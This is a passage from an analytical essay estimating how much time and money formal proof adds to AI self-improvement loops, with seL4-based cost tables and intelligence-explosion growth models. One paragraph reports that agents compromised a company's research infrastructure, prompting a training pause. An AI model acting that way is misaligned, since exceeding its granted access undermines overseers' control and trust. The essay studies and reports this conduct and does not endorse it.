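The same condition applies to people. If the reviewers have H hours a week between them, n · R can't exceed H.

Adding agents shortens the proof only up to a point. Suppose a change needs k proof goals, which take t hours each on average, and the slowest takes L hours. With m agents working in parallel,

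P ≥ max(k · t / m, L)

Once m reaches k · t / L, further agents can't make the proof any faster, because everyone is waiting for the slowest goal.

### A 500-line component

Consider a new component of 500 lines, such as a rewritten memory manager, that needs a proof of its own. The seL4 team needed 11 person-years for about 8,500 lines of C. At that rate the component would take

500 × 11 / 8,500 ≈ 0.65 person-years

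or about 31 weeks of one expert's time. At the salaries used earlier, that costs roughly $90,000 to $155,000.

The finished seL4 proof has about 7 goals per line of code, so the component would have about 3,500. Proving them with AI would cost about $44,000 at AxProverBase's $12.6 per problem, and would take 312 hours of model time at the 321 seconds Aria needed for an average lemma in the Iris library. A hundred agents could divide that into about 3 hours each, but Aria's slowest lemma in Iris took 4.7 hours. Iris has about as many lemmas as the component has goals, so 5 hours is a reasonable minimum, and about 66 agents are enough to reach it.

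These rates come from different projects, and each can vary by a factor of about ten. The number of goals comes from the seL4 operating-system kernel, the price from a mix of benchmarks, and the time from lemmas about concurrent programs. The table combines low and high figures from the projects described earlier. The low goal count is the 29,125 theorems in one seL4 dataset, and the high count includes every goal in the history of the seL4 proof.

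| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals per line of code | 2.9 | 7 | 14 |
| Price per goal | $1.47 | $12.6 | $68 |
| Time per goal | 97 seconds | 321 seconds | 706 seconds |
| Price of the whole proof | $2,100 | $44,000 | $476,000 |
| Model time | 39 hours | 312 hours | 1,373 hours |
| Time with 100 agents, if the work divides evenly | 24 minutes | 3 hours | 14 hours |

In the high case, AI costs at least three times as much as the human expert but still finishes within a day, compared with 31 weeks for the expert. So the evidence that AI has made proofs faster is much stronger than the evidence that it has made them cheaper.

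All three columns assume that somebody has already found the right lemmas. If an agent has to guess a new invariant, fail and guess again, the rounds run in sequence. In the earlier example, 20 such rounds took about four days, however many agents worked on them.

Checking the proof adds almost no time. At seL4's ratio of 19 lines of proof per line of code, the component's proof would be about 10,000 lines long, and Lean's kernel could check it in roughly 8 seconds.

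Later changes to the component require only repairs to the proof. If a typical change disturbed 5% of the goals, the repair would cover 175 of them and cost about $2,200. It would take 16 hours of model time, or about 10 minutes with 100 agents plus the time the slowest goal takes.

Whether a developer can afford this depends on its budget, and AI companies already spend heavily on agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The $44,000 proof would cost as much as 18 days of the median researcher's use, or about two days of the 90th-percentile researcher's. Ten median researchers use about $120,000 of AI a week, which would pay for proofs of two or three new components or for 54 proof repairs.

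### When people are the slowest part

The calculation so far leaves out the time people take to review the specification, assumed here to be one to eight hours per change. At seL4's ratio of specification to code, the 500-line component would have a specification of about 290 lines. A reviewer would read about 36 lines an hour if the review took eight hours, but would have to read about five a minute if it took one, which is hasty for a text in which any omission matters.

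Review is a small part of the dollar cost of a new component. An expert's hour costs about $73 to $125 at the salaries used earlier, so eight hours of review cost at most $1,000, compared with $44,000 for the proof. Repairing proofs costs $12.60 a goal, so eight hours of review cost as much as proving 46 to 79 goals. A change that needs a new specification but affects only a few dozen proofs therefore costs more to review than to prove.

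Review becomes the largest share of elapsed time before it becomes the largest share of cost, because people work about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. A loop that finished a proof every five hours, day and night, would complete about 34 changes a week. One reviewer could just keep up if each change took an hour to review. If each took eight hours, the loop would need almost seven full-time reviewers, and a proof finished on Friday evening would still wait until Monday.

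Behaviour-preserving optimisations escape this limit if a generator writes their specifications, because R then falls to almost zero for each change.

### How long the rest of the loop takes

The time spent on proof, review and checking matters only relative to D + E, which varies enormously. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) estimates that feedback loops in which AI helps to improve AI can take anywhere from seconds (redesigning the scaffold of prompts and tools around a model) to months (improving how companies pretrain models) to decades (replacing the light source that prints today's chips). The table adds six hours to loops of different lengths, five for the slowest lemma and one for review, with every step in sequence. The loop lengths are illustrative except for 30 hours, which is the midpoint of the time CryptOpt needed to search for faster cryptographic routines.

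| Change | Turn without proof | Turn with proof | Can anyone state the theorem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to an agent's scaffold | 1 minute | 361 times as long | Rarely |
| New block size for a GPU kernel | 1 hour | 7 times as long | Yes, once for all block sizes |
| Searched-for low-level routine | 30 hours | 1.2 times as long | Yes |
| New pretraining recipe | 60 days | 1.004 times as long | No |

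A proof gate would most slow changes such as prompt edits, which it mostly can't judge because whether an edited prompt helps is an experimental question. Six hours adds little to a pretraining run, where the gate could cover only the kernels and libraries that the run uses. The risk that proof sets the pace is concentrated in the second row, where a program can propose and measure the speed of many provable changes a day. Proving all the options correct once, as with AlphaEvolve's block sizes, removes the delay there.

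Other factors also limit the speed of research at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a chain of steps from designing an improvement to building it into a main training run, and warns that a failure at any step can hold up the rest. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, and computing power may matter more as the others ease. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites research showing that companies use most of their research and development computing power to produce data and run internal experiments, leaving less than half for final training runs. The head of a company that builds training environments for AI told Transformer that the shortage in that work is of human experts. More proof agents would relieve none of these limits, and they might compete for the same chips.

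Automation at OpenAI is uneven. According to company figures reported by EconoTimes, in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their unaided success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that runs finished models for users. That code can be optimised in many ways without changing its behaviour, so agents still often need help with the design in the area where proof would be most useful. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise from 23% in March to 46% in October doesn't measure ability alone.

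The amount of agent labour no longer looks like an obstacle. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. The 312 model-hours for the 500-line component equal 39 eight-hour days, about as much as the agents of 13 researchers worked in one day.

A delay may also hold a company back less than its length suggests, because the company can use its chips for other work in the meantime. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which models learn from rewards, on its newest models after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The pause lasted two weeks, as long as 56 of the six-hour proof delays. When OpenAI then restricted its Astra models to more secure environments, their share of the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, but other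 models used about 85% of the freed computing power.

Companies may also slow down on purpose. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company stop at agreed limits until it can understand and monitor its models well enough to go on. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both the proposal and the data use pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training. Under such limits, monitoring would set the pace and a few hours of proof would make no difference.

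### When everything else speeds up

Proof takes up a larger share of the time if AI speeds up the other steps. Suppose a turn takes 100 hours, 5 of them for proof. If everything except the proof became ten times faster, the turn would take 14.5 hours, and the proof's share would rise from 5% to 34%. The same arithmetic applies to coding. A reader discussing a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, notes that if half of a researcher's time goes on work other than coding, and the two can't replace each other, faster coding can at most double the output.

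There are signs of such a speed-up, though of very different sizes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI may have doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the assessment. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. By that measure, a one-week delay now loses about as much progress as a seven-week delay did before.

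Proof will probably speed up along with the rest of the work, because a computer can check a proof immediately and reinforcement learning works best when answers can be scored automatically. Writing and reviewing specifications may lag behind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extends METR's tests of AI on research work to longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that on the original tests, most of which a program could score, the length of task that models can complete had been doubling every four months. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, although newer models came closer than those of a year earlier. Designing an evaluation resembles writing a specification, since both require deciding in advance what counts as success.

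### Verification in chip design

Chip design shows how much delay an industry will accept. Surveys by the Wilson Research Group have long found that verification takes around half of a typical chip project's time, or somewhat more. By the formula above, such a project takes about twice as long as design alone. The surveys measure the burden of checking in general, since most verification time goes into simulating the chip and finding the causes of errors, and formal proof is used for selected parts.

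Chip companies accept the time verification takes because an error found after manufacturing can delay a chip by months and require a new set of production masks. Software is easier to repair, and a developer who can restore the previous version in a minute has less reason to double the length of a project. A GPU kernel used in a two-month training run is more like a chip, since an error discovered at the end could waste the whole run.

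### Is proof too expensive?

Until about 2024, the usual view was that proof cost too much for almost any software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the economic argument that, for most systems, the bugs a proof would remove were expected to cost less than the proof. He adds that users bear much of the cost of bugs, which gives developers even less reason to pay for proof. He also guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. His figure of half a person-day per line of code uses seL4's full 20 person-years. Counting only the 11 person-years spent on the proof itself gives about a third of a person-day per line.

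The argument was right about ordinary software but weaker for the code that AI training depends on. Suppose an undetected error in a kernel would spoil a training run worth $50 million. Paying a human expert $155,000 to verify the kernel makes sense if there is more than a 0.3% chance that the proof would catch an error the tests missed. If AI does the work for $44,000, the threshold is 0.09%. A large company could have paid the human price for its most important kernels, but it couldn't have waited 31 weeks for each new version to be verified.

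Kleppmann thinks AI removes the effort of writing proofs. Language models suit the task because the checker rejects any step they invent, and the model can try again. He thinks AI also increases the demand for proof, since he would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. When he wrote this in December 2025, experts still had to guide the process, and he expected full automation within a few years. In 2026, Aria achieved full automation for lemmas that experts had already stated. Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move to writing specifications, which he considered far easier than writing proofs by hand, and thought the remaining obstacle would be cultural.

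The economist Catalini, in *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*, generalises the point about difficulty moving. Progress builds on itself only if each new idea is checked before the next one relies on it, so when AI makes ideas easy to produce, checking becomes the limit. He considers checking to take almost no effort in mathematics and software, while a business strategy or a drug may take years to test. He predicts that fields where checking is easy will advance as fast as AI can produce ideas, while other fields will have to wait for each idea to be confirmed.

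The estimates here support that principle better than they support his main example. Catalini describes AI research as "instantly benchmarked, self-grading", and places it among the fields where progress will accelerate first. That description fits a GPU kernel, which a program can time in seconds and an agent can verify overnight, but it fits training recipes much less well, because confirming that a recipe is better takes repeated training runs. He also counts "the tests pass" and "the proof holds" as enough to close the loop, but the database that stopped storing data shows that neither is enough when a requirement is missing.

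Catalini's principle implies that effort in a self-improvement loop should move to the slowest check. For provable changes in 2026, the slowest check is usually specification review or the search for a missing invariant, while for all other changes it is the experiment.

### What a fixed delay does to an intelligence explosion

Some researchers expect self-improving AI to cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better successors ever faster. Simple models of this often predict singular growth, meaning that capability rises without limit before a finite date. Ord argues that whether growth is singular depends mainly on the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time.

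If the nth turn takes Tₙ, infinitely many turns fit into a finite period only if the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite. Turn times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to 2. Turn times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite sum, because they don't shrink fast enough. Ord proves that singular growth occurs exactly when the turn times have a finite sum and the gains add up without limit, however small each gain is.

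A minimum proof time per turn violates the condition on time. If every turn includes a proof time of at least P, n turns take at least n · P, which grows without limit as n increases, even if P is one second. A verification-gated loop with such a minimum therefore can't have singular growth, however much each turn improves the system.

It can still grow very fast, though. Ord describes an early model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers double the speed of computers, and so their own speed. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, then six months, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. If each doubling also needs a day of proof, the tenth takes about a day and a half of work, and from the eleventh on the proof takes longer than the work. About ten days after the original date of the singularity, the loop settles into roughly one doubling a day, which would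 multiply speed a billionfold in a month. Ord expects other limits to stop any real process well before that.

The effect of a delay is easier to see if each turn brings the same proportional gain. At 1% per turn, capability doubles after 70 turns. The table shows the doubling time with and without the six-hour delay.

| Rest of the turn | Doubling time without proof | Doubling time with proof |
|---|---|---|
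| 24 hours | 70 days | 87 days |
| 1 hour | 2.9 days | 20 days |
| 1 minute | 70 minutes | 17 days |

The delay hardly matters to a loop that takes a day, but it entirely determines the pace of a loop that takes a minute, where no improvement to other steps can bring the doubling time below about 17 days. Ord thinks a minimum doubling time is likely even when no proof is required, because most loops contain some step that needs a minimum amount of time. He expects growth to accelerate while AI replaces human work and shortens each turn, then to continue at a steady, faster rate once the turns can't get shorter. Proof would lower that final rate only if its delay were longer than the other unavoidable steps.

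Better AI would shorten some parts of the six hours more than others. Stronger models should prove the slowest lemma faster, and a change that breaks no invariant may need no slow lemma. Human review would still take an hour, which alone would hold the doubling time at about three days, even with reviewers working around the clock. Developers could reduce this delay by reviewing changes in batches or letting a generator write the specifications. Chlipala's self-compiling compiler has no proof delay per version, so its turns could keep getting shorter until the search for faster code or some other step set the limit.

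Ord warns that self-improvement could be dangerous even without singular growth. If AI made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would arrive each year. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times.

A strict proof gate would slow an intelligence explosion more by rejecting changes than by delaying them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common test for whether software improvements alone could sustain one while computing power stays roughly fixed:

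r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In the simplest models, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Davidson points out that past growth in computing power may inflate estimates of r, because some algorithms work better at larger scale, though he thinks the effect is probably small. If r is 1.2 when developers may adopt any change that works, a gate that admitted only provable changes and kept half of the growth in efficiency would lower r to 0.6. Half is a generous assumption, because experimental changes account for nearly all of the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability. A loop that accepts experimental changes on weaker evidence keeps those gains, but the proof delay no longer limits its speed, because those changes don't need a proof.
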